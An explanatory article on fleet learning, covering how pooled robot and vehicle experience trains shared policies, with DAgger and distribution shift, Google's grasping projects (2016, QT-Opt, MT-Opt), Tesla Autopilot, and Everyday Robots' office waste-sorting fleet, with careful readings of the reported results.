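# Fleet learning: how robots and vehicles improve from shared real-world experience

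## How a fleet of machines learns from shared experience

In fleet learning, many robots or vehicles gather experience at the same time, engineers train one model on all of it, and every machine then runs the improved model. Companies and laboratories have used versions of it for robot arms, driver assistance in private cars, and driverless taxis.

Fleet learning is attractive because physical practice is slow. A robot arm that needs ten seconds to pick up an object can make only 360 attempts in an hour, and a faster computer doesn't change that. A hundred arms can make 36,000, and whatever the shared model learns from one arm's failed grasp reaches the other ninety-nine with the next download. It is much less clear whether the hundred arms also improve a hundred times as fast, which depends on what kind of experience they gather and how often the model changes.

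The model is a policy, which turns what a machine senses into what it does. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots. Its policy takes in camera images, readings of the robot's own posture and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. An episode is one recorded attempt at a task, from the start to success or failure. A reward is a number that scores what happened. The simplest reward is 1 for an episode that succeeded and 0 for one that failed, so the average reward equals the success rate.

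### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle of collecting experience, retraining, checking the result and sending it to the fleet. First, each machine runs the shared policy while software logs its sensor readings and what its motors did.

A person or an automated check then has to label the outcome of each episode. For the 96 robots, human operators marked every episode as a success or a failure and reset the scene for the next attempt. Some tasks can be labeled automatically. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), the robot arms closed their grippers and then checked whether the grasp had worked.

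The next step is to choose what to upload and train on, because a fleet produces far too many recordings to treat them all equally. The 96-robot project puts successful episodes into a shared store, where new episodes replace the oldest ones. It then trains a single policy on the pooled episodes. The new policy has to be tested on something other than its training material, so the project ran 120 trials per task on two robots that had contributed no data. This guards against a policy that has only adapted to the quirks of particular machines.

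Finally, the policy goes back to the fleet. Tesla used much the same procedure for its cars in 2015, according to Fehrenbacher's *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (2015). The cars sent driving data to the cloud wirelessly, and Tesla trained its algorithms on the data, tested them and included them in a later software release.

The steps can overlap. Robots pause for resets and repairs at different times, and in the 96-robot project collection continued during training, so different robots could be running different versions of the policy at once. Experience gathered by the current policy is called on-policy data, while experience from older versions, hand-written scripts or people is called off-policy data. Off-policy data is usually plentiful because teams can keep it when the policy changes. But it may cover situations that the current policy no longer gets into and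 leave out those where that policy now fails.

### Where the training signal comes from

To learn from recordings, a training program also needs information about what the machine should have done. One source is human demonstration. A person does the task, by remote control or by driving the car, and the policy is trained to reproduce the person's action in each recorded situation. Because every moment of the recording includes an action to copy, demonstrations are the natural way to start training a policy. For robots, each hour of data takes about an hour of skilled labour. Cars are an exception because their owners drive anyway. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2015 that each driver using the company's Autopilot software in effect became an "expert trainer".

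People can also correct the machine while it works. A person watches and takes over when something goes wrong, and what the person does during this intervention becomes training data. Interventions produce less data than ordinary demonstrations, but the data is more targeted because it comes from situations that the policy handles badly. The drawback is that someone has to keep watching even when nothing happens. *Learning from Fleet Experience* treats this as the central constraint, because a company can add robots faster than it can add people to supervise them.

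A machine can learn from its own successes and failures without anyone showing it the right action, as long as each attempt is labeled and the scene is reset before the next. But the label "failed" does not identify which of several hundred movements caused the failure, or what would have worked instead. Levine and colleagues addressed this by training a network to predict, from a camera image and a proposed motion, how likely a grasp was to succeed. Failed grasps were then just as valid for training as successful ones, and the arm could choose the motion with the highest predicted chance of success.

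The 96-robot project trains robots to imitate only successful episodes and uses failed ones to decide which successes to emphasize. Software takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before a failed episode ended, searches the shared store for the most similar stretches of successful episodes, and makes training draw on those more often. The failure and the matching successes can come from different robots. The method cannot supply examples of an action that no robot has yet carried out in a successful episode.

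Projects tend to mix these sources. The 96-robot project began with demonstrations, went on to human corrections, and turned to the robots' own results only once the policy was fairly competent.

### Why one large batch is not enough

A policy's own actions affect which situations it meets next. This causes problems for the simplest approach, which is to collect an enormous set of demonstrations, train on it once and stop. Suppose engineers train a steering policy on recordings of careful drivers, nearly all of which show a car in the middle of its lane. When the policy eventually steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge, where the policy has few examples to go on. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, which takes the car further out. A gap like this between the situations in a policy's training data and those it meets in use is called distribution shift.

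Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible), and let ε be the average rate at which the policy's choice differs from the expert's in situations the expert gets into. The policy's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, a bound that two of the three had proved in earlier work. T is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain, which may be nearly T.

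With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 100. That is the maximum total loss over 100 steps, so the bound allows a policy that agrees with the expert 99% of the time to fail completely. This happens if the policy always makes its one mistake per hundred steps on the first step and cannot recover. In a less contrived case, the policy has a 1% chance of erring at each step and fails at every step after its first error, which gives an expected loss of about 37 steps. Ross and colleagues also cite an example from Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item but, in use, must predict from its own previous output. The formula for that case gives about 29 mistakes in a hundred.

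More demonstrations help by lowering ε, but to bring the bound down to the cost of a single step, the policy would have to err only once in ten thousand steps instead of once in a hundred.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and it changes where the data comes from:

1. An expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recordings.
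2. That policy takes control, blunders included. For every situation it reaches, the expert states what the right action would have been.
3. These answers join the earlier data, and the next policy learns from the combined set.
4. The second and third steps repeat for many rounds, and at the end one keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

The expert may also control the machine part of the time in early rounds, because the first policies can lead it into situations that no later policy will.

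After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus an amount that does not grow with T. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, uTε is 1, while the extra cost with plain imitation could reach 100.

The comparison assumes conditions that are hard for real machines to meet. The expert has to label every situation the policy visits, which was feasible in the video games on which Ross and colleagues tested DAgger (a kart race and Super Mario Bros.) but would be exhausting for a person supervising a car. Mistakes also have to be recoverable. If the expert can correct them within a few steps, u stays a small constant. For a dropped glass or a collision, u can be as large as T, in which case uTε equals T²ε and DAgger loses its advantage. The two formulas also don't use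 quite the same ε. Under DAgger, ε is the error of the best single policy on the data collected over all the rounds. That data covers a wider range of situations than the expert's own, so ε may well be larger than 0.01.

The proof also requires a strongly convex loss function, a condition that neural network training does not generally meet. If each round brings unlimited data, on the order of uT rounds are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. If each round brings only a handful of runs, the proof needs on the order of u²T² rounds. In the worked example, that means about a hundred rounds in the first case and ten thousand in the second, though a real task may need far fewer than the proof does.

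A fleet that receives each new policy and sends back what happened follows much the same loop. The match is imperfect because nobody labels every situation that thousands of cars meet, and interventions cover only the moments when a person chose to act, so the guarantee does not carry over directly. Data collection still has to be repeated, because a policy's mistakes appear only once that policy is running. Extra machines shorten the collection within each round, but they cannot reveal those mistakes any earlier, so fleet learning takes a minimum amount of calendar time.

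### From remote brains to "fleet learning"

Roboticists had moved robots' computing out of their bodies well before anyone trained policies this way. Inaba (1997), in *Remote-Brained Robots*, described robots whose "brain" was in a separate computer, connected to the body wirelessly. The stated motive in *A Platform for Robotics Research Based on the Remote-Brained Robot Approach* (Inaba, Kagami and colleagues, 2000) was computing power rather than pooled experience. Common sense in the real world seemed to require massively parallel computers, which a nimble robot cannot carry.

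The pooling of experience began with cloud computing. *Cloud Robotics and Automation* (Goldberg and Kehoe, 2013) credits James Kuffner of Google with introducing the term "cloud robotics" in 2010. Kuffner's slides from that year, *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (2010), used the University of Tokyo's small humanoids of the 1990s to illustrate separating hardware from software. He also imagined robots feeding a common "knowledge database" from which others could learn about new objects, places and behaviours, according to Guizzo's *Robots With Their Heads in the Clouds*. The article also cautioned that controlling a robot's motion depends on fast feedback and would gain little from distant computers. The 96-robot project of 2026 nonetheless computed its policy's outputs in the cloud, a short sequence of commands at a time.

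Goldberg and Kehoe described an early system in which a robot photographed an object and sent the picture to a Google server. The server identified the object and returned a three-dimensional model with ready-made grasps. The robot tried one and sent back the outcome, which was used to update the models. The robots shared a library of objects and grasps rather than a single policy. *A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation* (2015) listed "collective robot learning" as one of four benefits of the cloud and took it to mean robots sharing trajectories, control policies and outcomes.

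Tesla gave the idea its popular name, "fleet learning", in October 2015, when it released Autopilot, software that steered within a lane and changed lanes on highways. "When one car learns something, they all learn it," Musk told reporters. The phrase had a narrower meaning then than it does now. evo's *Tesla launches Autopilot function, won't build 'boring autonomous pods'* explained it as largely an average of the paths drivers took on each stretch of road. Musk's example was a highway where the lane markings suddenly jump a foot to one side. A car relying on its camera alone would follow the markings, but the record of other drivers' paths would keep it on a smooth line.

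That is closer to a shared map than to a retrained policy. It would also explain Musk's remark, which Teslarati relayed from a reporter's tweets, that improvements would arrive even without a software update. The retraining that Fehrenbacher described happened alongside it, on the slower schedule of software releases. Tesla's *Third Quarter 2015 Shareholder Letter* (2015) reported that the company was collecting data from more than a million miles a day. On 23 October, Musk promised an update with "improved fleet learning!" in a tweet that Korosec quoted in *Elon Musk* (2015). A year later, Tesla's *Q3 16 Update Letter* (2016) told investors that fleet learning meant every car with Autopilot would "naturally get better over time".

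## Google's robot arms learning to grasp, 2016 to 2021

In September 2015, a month before Tesla released Autopilot, Pinto and Gupta (2015) of Carnegie Mellon University published *Supersizing Self-supervision*, an experiment on how much one robot could learn by practising alone. They had a two-armed Baxter robot try about 50,000 times to pick up objects from a cluttered table. Comparable experiments had used a few hundred attempts. For each attempt, software chose a random point near an object and a random angle, and an arm closed its fingers there and lifted. Force readings from the gripper showed whether it was holding anything.

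Only 8% of the random attempts succeeded. Pinto and Gupta trained a neural network on the results to predict, from a small patch of the camera image, which of 18 gripper angles would work there. They then used the network to choose where the robot tried next. The success rate rose to 38%, and about 2,000 of these attempts did more to improve the network's accuracy than 20,000 random ones. Many of the failures were now at places the network had wrongly rated as graspable, so training on them corrected its mistakes. In the final test, the robot succeeded on 66% of its attempts with objects it had never seen before.

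All this took 700 hours. The robot ran for eight to ten hours a day, so it practiced for 70 to 88 days, and afterward it still failed a third of the time.

### Up to 14 arms at once

Levine and colleagues at Google collected about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, sixteen times as many as Pinto and Gupta, in less calendar time. They ran between 6 and 14 arms at a time, each with an over-the-shoulder camera pointed into a bin of household and office objects.

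The extra arms account for only part of the difference. Levine (2016), in *Deep Learning for Robots*, put the total at about 3,000 robot-hours (one robot working for one hour), a little over four times Baxter's 700. The rest of the difference came from speed, since each attempt took about 13 seconds instead of 50. The arms were idle for much of the time. Over 60 days, 3,000 robot-hours averages 50 a day, which is under four hours per arm if all 14 were in use and a little over eight if only six were.

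The grasp predictor is a neural network that takes in the current camera picture, a second picture from before the gripper came into view, and a proposed motion, which is a shift in three dimensions plus a turn about the vertical axis. It predicts the probability that the gripper would pick something up if it made that motion and then closed. An attempt with ten steps yields ten training examples. Each pairs the picture at one step with the motion from that point to where the gripper finally closed, and all ten are labeled by whether the attempt succeeded.

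A network that scores motions still leaves the arm with endlessly many motions to choose from. Levine and colleagues searched among them with the cross-entropy method, a general technique for finding good inputs to a function by repeated sampling:

1. Software draws 64 candidate motions at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the gripper's current position.
2. The network scores all 64, and the software keeps the best six.
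3. The software fits a new distribution to those six and draws 64 more candidates from it.
4. After three batches, the arm starts on the best motion found.

That makes 192 predictions per decision, and the system made two to five decisions a second, using a new picture each time. It also compared the best motion's predicted chance of success with that of closing the gripper immediately. If closing had at least 90% of the best motion's chance, the gripper closed. If it had less than half, the arm rose clear of the objects before moving on. For example, if the best motion was rated at 0.80, the gripper would close if closing was rated at 0.75, and the arm would rise if closing was rated at 0.30.

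Looking again during the movement nearly halved the failure rate. Levine and colleagues built a second system with the same network design and training data, but it looked only once, picked a spot and moved there. Over 30 attempts to empty a bin, it failed 33.7% of the time, against 17.5% for the system that kept looking. A hand-engineered system with a depth camera failed 50.8% of the time.

The system labelled each grasp attempt automatically. If the fingers stopped more than a centimetre apart, something was between them, so the attempt counted as a success. That check can miss thin objects, so the arm also photographed the bin, dropped whatever it was holding, and photographed the bin again. A difference between the two pictures meant it had been holding something.

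The arms began with random two-step motions, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. Those random attempts make up about half of the data, and the latest version of the network at the time guided the rest. Levine described retraining as a daily cycle in Google's announcement, but according to the paper, the network was updated only four times over the two months. By the end, attempts took ten steps and about 70% succeeded, even though the arms still made one decision in ten at random for variety.

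People had to do little beyond switching the system on and periodically swapping the objects in the bins, which kept the data varied. The grippers wore down unevenly over the months, so the fingers of different arms ended up with visibly different shapes. The cameras also sat at slightly different angles. These differences were partly useful for training, because a network that has to work on 14 slightly different arms can't rely on the exact geometry of any one of them. Levine and colleagues did not expect the trained network to work on a very different robot, or to carry over from flat surfaces to shelves and narrow cubbies.

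### What eight times the data bought

Levine and colleagues also trained versions of the network on only the first part of the data, to estimate how well it would have performed at earlier points in the collection. They then tested each version four times on emptying a bin of unfamiliar objects, with 30 grasps per test.

| Share of the attempts used | Training images | Failure rate over 30 grasps |
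|---|---|---|
| First 12% (about an eighth) | 182,249 | 47.5% |
| First 25% | 407,729 | 36.7% |
| First 50% | 900,162 | 25.0% |
| All (about 800,000 attempts) | 2,898,410 | 17.5% |

Each doubling of the data removed between 23% and 32% of the failures. A steady proportional gain like this is a power law, and a straight line fitted to the four points on logarithmic scales gives

failure rate ≈ 17.5% × (share of the attempts)^−0.48

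Halving the failure rate therefore takes 2^(1/0.48), or about 4.2, times as many attempts. Cutting it from 17.5% to 1% would take nearly 390 times the data, or some 310 million attempts. Fourteen arms working day and night at the 2016 pace would need more than nine years to make that many. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows why adding arms would not be enough on its own.

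The fit is rough, partly because later attempts had more steps, so the second half of the attempts supplied more than two thirds of the images. Measured in images, the exponent is about −0.37, and halving the failures takes six and a half times the data. The attempts also became better aimed, because the early ones were random and the later ones came from improving versions of the network. If Pinto and Gupta's experience is a guide, another 400,000 random attempts would have helped less than the last doubling did.

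Each figure also comes from 120 grasps, so 17.5% means 21 failures, which could easily have been 15 or 28. Counting only the first ten grasps of each try, when the bin still holds plenty of easy objects, gives an exponent of about −0.73. "About four times the data to halve the failures" is a fair summary of this experiment, but it would be a mistake to treat the exponent as a constant of robot learning.

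### QT-Opt: a better use of fewer grasps

The network of 2016 could only judge motions that end in a grasp. When a block sits wedged among others, the best first move may be to push it free, which picks up nothing by itself. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, replaced the grasp predictor with a Q-function. This is a network that estimates the total reward a robot can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts as well as possible from then on. It should satisfy the equation

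Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s is the present situation, a the action, r the immediate reward and s′ the situation that follows. The maximum runs over every action a′ that the robot could take next, and γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. Training compares the two sides of the equation on recorded steps and adjusts the network to bring them closer together.

In QT-Opt, the robot received a reward of 1 for ending an attempt with an object in its raised gripper, and lost 0.05 for each step before the end. Suppose the network estimates the value of the best available final action at 0.90. With future value discounted by a factor of 0.9, the action that led to this situation is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.76, and the one before it −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.63. A push that sets up a good grasp therefore gets a high value, although it earns no reward at the time.

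The equation holds however the action was chosen, so the network could learn from off-policy data. Kalashnikov and colleagues began with a simple hand-written script that succeeded on 15% to 30% of its attempts, switched to the learned policy once it succeeded half the time, and kept the data from every experiment for the next one. They again used the cross-entropy method to find the maximum, with two batches of 64 candidates. Taking the maximum of uncertain estimates tends to select ones that are too high, and these errors then feed into the estimates for earlier steps. To reduce this problem, they computed the value with two older copies of the network and used the lower result, which raised success on the real robots from 63% to 81% with the same data.

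The seven arms relied on a much larger computing system. They sent their recordings to a shared store, where programs also kept reloading old attempts from disk. About 1,000 computing jobs calculated the right-hand side of the equation for these recordings, and ten graphics processors adjusted the network to match. Training took up to 15 million adjustments, which at about 40 a second is a little over four days. In the final phase the arms practised while training went on and received a new version of the policy every ten minutes, whereas a round had taken weeks in 2016.

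Over four months the arms made 580,000 attempts on more than 1,000 objects. The paper and *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Irpan and Pastor, 2018) both give the total as about 800 robot-hours. At that total, each attempt would have taken about five seconds, which seems too short for attempts of up to 20 steps. If the figure means 800 hours with all seven arms working, each attempt took about 35 seconds, which is more believable. The number of attempts is therefore a safer basis than hours for comparison with 2016.

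In the main test, each of the seven arms made 102 attempts to grasp objects that had not appeared in training, and any object it picked up went back into the bin.

| Method | Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 400,000 grasps from QT-Opt's data | 67% |
| 2016 method | 900,000 grasps of its own | 78% |
| QT-Opt | 320,000 off-policy grasps | 78% |
| QT-Opt | 580,000 off-policy grasps | 87% |
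| QT-Opt | 580,000 off-policy and 28,000 on-policy grasps | 96% |

The 900,000 grasps probably include a second experiment, with eight robots of another type, which was added in a later version of *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*. QT-Opt matched the older method with about a third as many grasps, so the algorithm mattered as well as the volume of data. The gap was even larger in simulation, where QT-Opt reached 88% with data from 30 robots and the 2016 method reached 85% with data from 1,000 robots, so the better algorithm made more difference there than a fleet over thirty times as large.

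The last row of the table is the most relevant to fleet learning. Adding 28,000 grasps, less than 5% of the existing data, cut the failure rate from 13% to 4%. On the 2016 curve, 5% more data would have cut it only to about 12.7%. Even QT-Opt's own steeper improvement between 320,000 and 580,000 grasps would have predicted about 12.5%. The added grasps were different because they were on-policy, so they showed the mistakes the current policy was making, as the theory of distribution shift predicts. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggested that these grasps corrected cases where the network overestimated the value of actions it had rarely seen.

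The new grasps had an influence far out of proportion to their number, because the team gradually raised their share of the training material from 1% to 50%. The network also received further training in this phase, which may account for some of the gain. A variant with a different rule for ending an attempt also improved with the same procedure, from 81% to 95%, so the effect was not a fluke of one training run.

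Older data also remained useful if it was varied. In simulation, Kalashnikov and colleagues compared 300,000 recorded steps from a script with 300,000 from a half-trained policy. Both had succeeded on about 30% of their attempts. Training on the script's data alone gave a success rate of 20%, and training on the policy's data alone gave 37%. Training on 150,000 steps from each gave 86%. The script always moved down, closed the gripper and moved up, so its recordings contained little about what happens when a robot does something else at those moments. A fleet that runs one rigid program could have the same problem, however many hours it logs.

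QT-Opt learned some behaviors that would have been hard to program. The policy separated interlocked blocks before picking one up, and it followed objects that rolled away. When experimenters pushed a tennis ball out of reach just as the gripper was about to close, the policy still grasped it in 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for the 2016 method.

The 96% success rate depends on the test, however. In a harder version, one arm had 30 grasps to empty a bin of 28 objects, without any being put back. Over five runs, QT-Opt succeeded on 76% of its grasps and the older method on 72%, a difference small enough to be chance. QT-Opt did better on the first ten grasps, by 88% to 76%, but towards the end both methods were left with the smallest objects. A small black lock kept getting stuck in a corner that the arm could not reach, which more training data would not have fixed.

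Keeping the seven arms busy also took human work, even though they were described as autonomous. Someone replaced the objects every four hours during business hours. Nobody was there at night or on weekends, so a hardware fault could stop an arm for hours. The training software therefore tied the number of adjustments to the number of new grasps, so that it wouldn't keep training on the same few recordings while the arms were stopped.

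### MT-Opt: twelve tasks from one pool of data

More than half a million grasps went into learning a single skill, and a useful robot needs many. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) asked whether several tasks could share practice. Their seven arms practised 12 tasks with plastic food and a divided plate. One task was to lift any object, seven were to lift a specific object, such as the carrot or the sausage, and four were to place an object on the plate or in a given section of it.

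The arms recorded about 800,000 episodes, as many as in 2016, but over 16 months instead of two. *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Hausman and Chebotar, 2021) puts the practice at 9,600 robot-hours, equal to 57 days of nonstop work by all seven arms, or about an eighth of the 16 months. The Covid-19 pandemic interrupted the project, and the team later set the robots up again in another laboratory, with different lighting and backgrounds.

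Checking the results was harder than before, because an arm that had to lift the carrot might lift the banana instead. A second network classified the final image of each episode by which tasks the robot had completed. People labeled about 5,000 images per task to train this network, and had to keep labeling more as the lighting changed or the robots got into situations it misclassified. Motorized hinges on the bins shuffled the contents and tipped them back for the next episode, so the arms could work around the clock without anyone resetting the scene.

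Since the judging network could grade any episode for any task, one recording could provide training data for several tasks. If an arm practising "lift any object" picked up the carrot, the episode also counted as a success for "lift the carrot" and a failure for "lift the banana". Kalashnikov and colleagues compared sharing no episodes between tasks, sharing them only among similar tasks (lifting with lifting, placing with placing), and sharing them among all tasks. Because "lift any object" had 635,000 episodes and several other tasks had about 5,000, they also tested whether it helped to balance the training batches so that each task appeared equally often and with a fixed proportion of successes. In every case, one network learned all 12 tasks.

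| Sharing between tasks | Balanced batches | Average success, 12 tasks | Average success, six rarest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32% | 18% |
| None | Yes | 55% | 42% |
| Similar tasks | No | 46% | 32% |
| Similar tasks | Yes | 58% | 50% |
| All tasks | No | 21% | 13% |
| All tasks | Yes | 35% | 21% |

Google's announcement compared MT-Opt's 50% on the rarest tasks with 1% for networks each trained on a single task's data. The gain is real, but the table shows that sharing recordings accounted for only a small part of it. Balancing alone raised the average from 32% to 55%. Sharing among similar tasks then added three points to the average, which could be partly chance, and eight points on the rarest tasks, which is more convincing. Sharing everything hurt performance, because a task's own informative failures were far outnumbered by irrelevant ones. For example, an episode of placing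 food on a plate counts as a failure to lift the banana, but the network learns little about lifting bananas from it.

Failures from similar tasks can be very valuable. For the sausage task, Kalashnikov and colleagues trained a separate network on all 12,000 successes and 4,600 failures, and it succeeded 3% of the time. MT-Opt trained on the same successes but also on the failures from other lifting tasks, many of which were successful lifts of something else, and it succeeded 39% of the time. Learning several tasks in one network also helped, even with identical data. A network that learned all 12 tasks lifted an arbitrary object 89% of the time and placed one on the plate 85% of the time, compared with 82% and 63% for a network that learned only those two tasks.

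Pooling data did little for lifting any object, the task with the most data. A network trained only on that task scored 88%, compared with 89% for MT-Opt. Pooling helped more on tasks with little data of their own, including new ones. After less than a day of practice on seven arms, MT-Opt could pick up a cloth 70% of the time and cover an object with it 44% of the time, while a network without the earlier data succeeded 33% and 5% of the time. After another 16,000 episodes, MT-Opt's success rates rose to 92% and 79%. Hausman and Chebotar described those last two figures as "zero-shot", meaning without any practice on the task, but according to the paper they came after both rounds of practice.

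Google extended this work to office buildings with a fleet of waste-sorting robots. *Robotic deep RL at scale* (Levine and Herzog, 2023) names the grasping and multi-task projects among the fleet's forerunners. By 2026, grasping had become one step within longer tasks, such as those in the 96-robot project.

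## Google's robots sorting waste in office buildings

Google's researchers chose the objects in the grasping arms' bins, but from 2021 a fleet of the company's robots also had to handle whatever office workers threw away. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao et al., 2023) describes how 23 one-armed robots on wheels sorted waste at 30 stations in three office buildings. The project ran for 24 months and used 9,527 robot-hours of experience, almost the same as MT-Opt's 9,600.

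The robots came from Everyday Robots, a company that Google's parent, Alphabet, had developed in X, its laboratory for long-shot projects. Brøndmo (2021), the company's "Chief Robot Officer", wrote in *Everyday robots are (slowly) leaving the lab* that he wanted robots to sort trash, wipe café tables and tidy meeting rooms, and eventually to help older people stay independent.

Each waste station had three bins, for recycling, compost and landfill, and people often used the wrong one. Each episode covered one object. The robot received a reward of 1 if it moved a misplaced object to the right bin, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depended on which bin the object came from, but the camera picture no longer shows this once the object is in the gripper. Herzog and colleagues gave the network a short memory covering the last six steps. Without it, the share of misplaced objects that the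 robots sorted fell from 84% to 70%.

### From a simple script to a weekly round

A robot that moves at random will almost never sort a piece of waste, so it gets few rewards to learn from. Herzog and colleagues started with the easier task of lifting, using a script that chose any object it detected and tried to pick it up. The script succeeded about 20% of the time. They ran it in simulation and in a "robot classroom", a practice room where 20 robots stood at 20 waste stations.

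The team made the script deliberately imprecise because QT-Opt, the training method they reused from the grasping project, had learned poorly from a rigid script. This script chose its movements as QT-Opt does, by sampling many candidates, and scored each by how close it would bring the gripper to the next planned position. The recordings therefore contained the same kind of variation that the learned policy would later produce.

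Simulation made practice easier to get, but its images did not look like photographs. A separate network, trained on both simulated and real images, made the simulated ones more realistic. The simulated physics also caused problems. In early experiments the simulator treated empty chip bags as rigid, so the policy learned to end the attempt as soon as it saw one, even in the real world. The team had to simulate bags that bend before the policy could learn to press down and pinch them.

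With these two starting points, robots occasionally moved an object to another bin, and very occasionally to the right one. To get more successes, the team trained one network, as in MT-Opt, on 15 tasks of increasing difficulty, from lifting any object to sorting. Once the network had learned these tasks, the robots practised only sorting.

A vision network, trained on 30,000 labelled pictures from the robots, also helped the policy recognize waste. It found the misplaced objects and marked each with a dot whose colour showed the correct bin. The policy received this marked picture alongside the ordinary camera image, so it mainly had to handle grasping. Without the dots, it sorted only 59% of the objects.

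From then on, the robots ran the latest policy for about a week at a time, and the team trained a new one each round on all the data so far, drawing real and simulated episodes in equal numbers. Training produced many versions of the network, and the team used a score calculated from recordings it had held back to pick one, which was quicker than trying every version on robots. In the scaling experiment, a new policy took over data collection only if it beat the previous one.

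People labeled every episode by looking at images and marking whether the robot had sorted the object. The grasping arms of 2016 had labeled their own attempts, and MT-Opt had used a network for most of its labeling, but it is harder to check automatically whether a greasy paper cup is in the right bin. Labeling the project's 572,500 episodes would have taken about 800 hours at five seconds each. People also reshuffled the waste in the practice room several times a day.

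### Half a million episodes from one room

| Place | Robots | Months | Episodes | Episodes per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice room | 20 | 4 | 540,000 | 135,000 |
| Office buildings | 23 | 14 | 32,500 | 2,300 |

The practice room produced nearly 60 times as much data per month as the offices, with slightly fewer robots. The office robots had too little waste to sort. They made 3,803 visits to waste stations, about nine a day for the whole fleet, and recorded eight or nine episodes per visit. The Covid-19 pandemic kept many workers at home for much of that time, and even in normal times the supply of waste varied with the hour and the day. Adding robots to the same buildings would have divided the same waste among more of them.

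A deployed fleet with many robots can therefore still gather experience slowly, because the pace depends on the work. The office data made up less than 6% of the total, but it also showed which combinations of waste to practice. Most combinations in the offices appeared only once, so a robot couldn't try again after a mistake. Herzog and colleagues rebuilt the most common ones in the practice room, where robots could attempt them repeatedly, and updated the selection from time to time. The office pictures also improved the vision network and the network that made simulated images realistic.

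In effect, the team used the offices to find out what the robots needed to practise, then had them practise it repeatedly in the practice room. This works for common problems but helps less with the long tail, the many situations that are each too rare for anyone to choose to recreate. Herzog and colleagues did not test a policy trained on all the data except the office episodes, so how much those 32,500 attempts contributed directly is unknown.

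### What the real data added

The main test used nine waste arrangements copied from the offices, with 46 misplaced objects in total. The robot had up to 20 attempts to sort everything at each station.

| Policy | Objects sorted |
|---|---|
| Simulation only, with a poor starting policy | 46% |
| Simulation only | 67% |
| Script with further hand-engineering | 71% |
| Simulation and all real data | 84% |

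The real episodes cut the share of objects left unsorted by about half, from 33% to 16%. That is a substantial gain, but half a million episodes is a lot of data for it, and the "simulation only" policy already sorted about two-thirds of the objects. Even that policy benefited from real images, which robots in the field had supplied for its vision network.

The hand-engineered script is a useful comparison because fleet learning has to compete with ordinary programming. Engineers had kept improving the original script, for example by changing how the gripper approached large lunch boxes, but did not use its new data for training. The improved script did slightly better than the policy trained in simulation, but the learned policy then overtook it without further programming. Herzog and colleagues said they did not know which approach would do better with much more engineering or much more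 data.

They also trained policies on a quarter and on half of the real data, and performance rose with each increase. On three further scenes, which included objects the robots had never handled, such as a keyboard, a banana and a face mask, the largest gain came from going from half of the data to all of it. If performance had followed a power law like the one for the 2016 grasping data, each doubling would have brought a smaller absolute gain. The larger gain from the last doubling suggests that more data could still have improved the policy's handling of new objects considerably.

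The evidence for that is thin, though. The three scenes contained fewer than 20 misplaced objects, so a couple of lucky grasps could noticeably shift the result. The nine main scenes are only somewhat better. In a single pass through them, each object accounts for two percentage points, so the difference between 67% and 84% is about eight objects.

### Real offices, real waste

Herzog and colleagues tested whether the policy depended on the practice room by setting up a similar scene at one station in each building. The robots sorted 93% of the objects at those stations and 92.7% in the practice room. Both figures are above the 84% average, presumably because the staged scene was easier than some of the nine scenes. The comparison shows that different lighting, floors and surroundings made almost no difference when the waste was familiar.

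For waste that people had actually thrown away, the team instead weighed the misplaced objects before and after the robot's visit and calculated how much of that weight the robot had removed.

| Period | Days | Visits weighed | Reduction in misplaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 160 | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 165 | 15 | 53% |
| May to August 2022 | 104 | 277 | 39% |

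The 93% from the practice room and the 39% from the real bins can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of objects and the second is a share of weight. Suppose a 300-gram lunch box and nine 5-gram napkins are in the wrong bins. A robot that moves all the napkins and leaves the box has sorted 90% of the objects but removed only 13% of the misplaced weight. Large items were among the hardest to grasp, and some, such as the packaging for a keyboard, were too big for the gripper. The real bins also contained spilled liquids, old food and tightly packed piles, none of which appeared in the staged scene.

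The drop from 53% to 39% is at least measured in the same units. Herzog and colleagues noted that it came when workers returned to the offices and the robots encountered a much wider range of waste. This distribution shift came from a change in the surroundings rather than from the policy's own mistakes, and experience collected in quiet offices covered less of what the robots now encountered. The measured results got worse even though the policy had presumably improved in the meantime.

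Those numbers are uncertain too. The 53% comes from only 15 visits in 165 days, and two of the three periods overlap. Altogether the table covers 343 of the 3,803 visits, and Herzog and colleagues do not explain the gap. The last row, with 277 visits, is the best estimate of how the fleet did in a busy office. There the fleet still removed well over a third of the misplaced weight, which is useful for a job where mistakes do little harm, but much less than the practice room results would suggest.

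### Everyday Robots closes

Everyday Robots no longer existed as a company when Google announced these results in April 2023. In January, Alphabet had said it would lay off about 12,000 people, or 6% of its workforce. Everyday Robots was one of the few projects it shut down in that round of cuts, according to *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023). *Alphabet’s layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria* (Morris, 2023) reports that Alphabet switched off more than 100 robots.

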